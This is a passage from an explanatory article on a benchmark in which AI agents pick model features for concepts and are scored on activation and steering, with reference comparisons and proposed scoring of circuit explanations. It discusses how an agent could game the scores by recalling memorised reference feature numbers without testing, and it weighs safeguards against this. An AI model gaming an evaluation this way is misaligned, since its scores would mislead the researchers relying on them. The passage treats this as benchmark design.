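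These scores can credit a good answer that isn't in the key. On the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a different feature from the reference and scored 100 for activation and 88.75 for steering, compared with 100 and 85 for the reference. It would have scored zero if graded on matching the key. The scores also showed that Claude Opus 5 had chosen badly, since its feature scored 41.7 for activation and 0 for steering. In Claude's own tests, that feature had responded more strongly to an English sentence than to the Portuguese translation.

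The benchmark's third score uses the reference feature again, comparing how prominently it and Sol's feature respond to the concept. On the Portuguese texts, Sol's feature ranked about 643rd on average among all the features in the layer, while the reference ranked 13th. Sol therefore scored only 4 out of 100.

Across all 20 tasks, the best agent averaged 92.9 for activation and the reference features 98.9. The gap was much larger for steering, with 31.5 for the agent and 57.8 for the reference features. The activation comparison slightly favours the reference features because the researchers had used the same hidden texts to choose or check those features.

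A high steering score can also be misleading. For real estate listings, one feature that agents considered scored 94.4, against 39.4 for the reference, but it made 52.5% of the model's answers incoherent or badly repetitive. Tan and colleagues record such failures separately and don't deduct them from the score.

An agent that remembered the number of a reference feature would score well without running any tests. Kimi K3 found the Portuguese reference feature by experiment and earned its full scores of 100 and 85, but an agent that recalled the number would have earned the same. Hiding the test texts stops agents from tailoring their choice of feature to those texts, but it doesn't stop them from using a remembered number. As with the swap test, though, memory helps an agent's score only if it is accurate.

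Researchers could score circuit explanations in a similar way. A second language model would read an agent's description of a head and predict what the head does on new sentences, such as which token gets the most attention. They would then run the model containing the head and count the correct predictions. If an agent repeated the published role of head 14.13, the second model would predict attention on the right object and be wrong in 98% of examples.

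An agent that recited an accurate published role would still score well. The experimenters could therefore score the published description in the same way and credit the agent only for improving on it. The agent that studied head 9.9 might earn credit for reporting that the head doesn't work for companies, because that claim goes beyond the published role. A few new sentences would be enough to test it.
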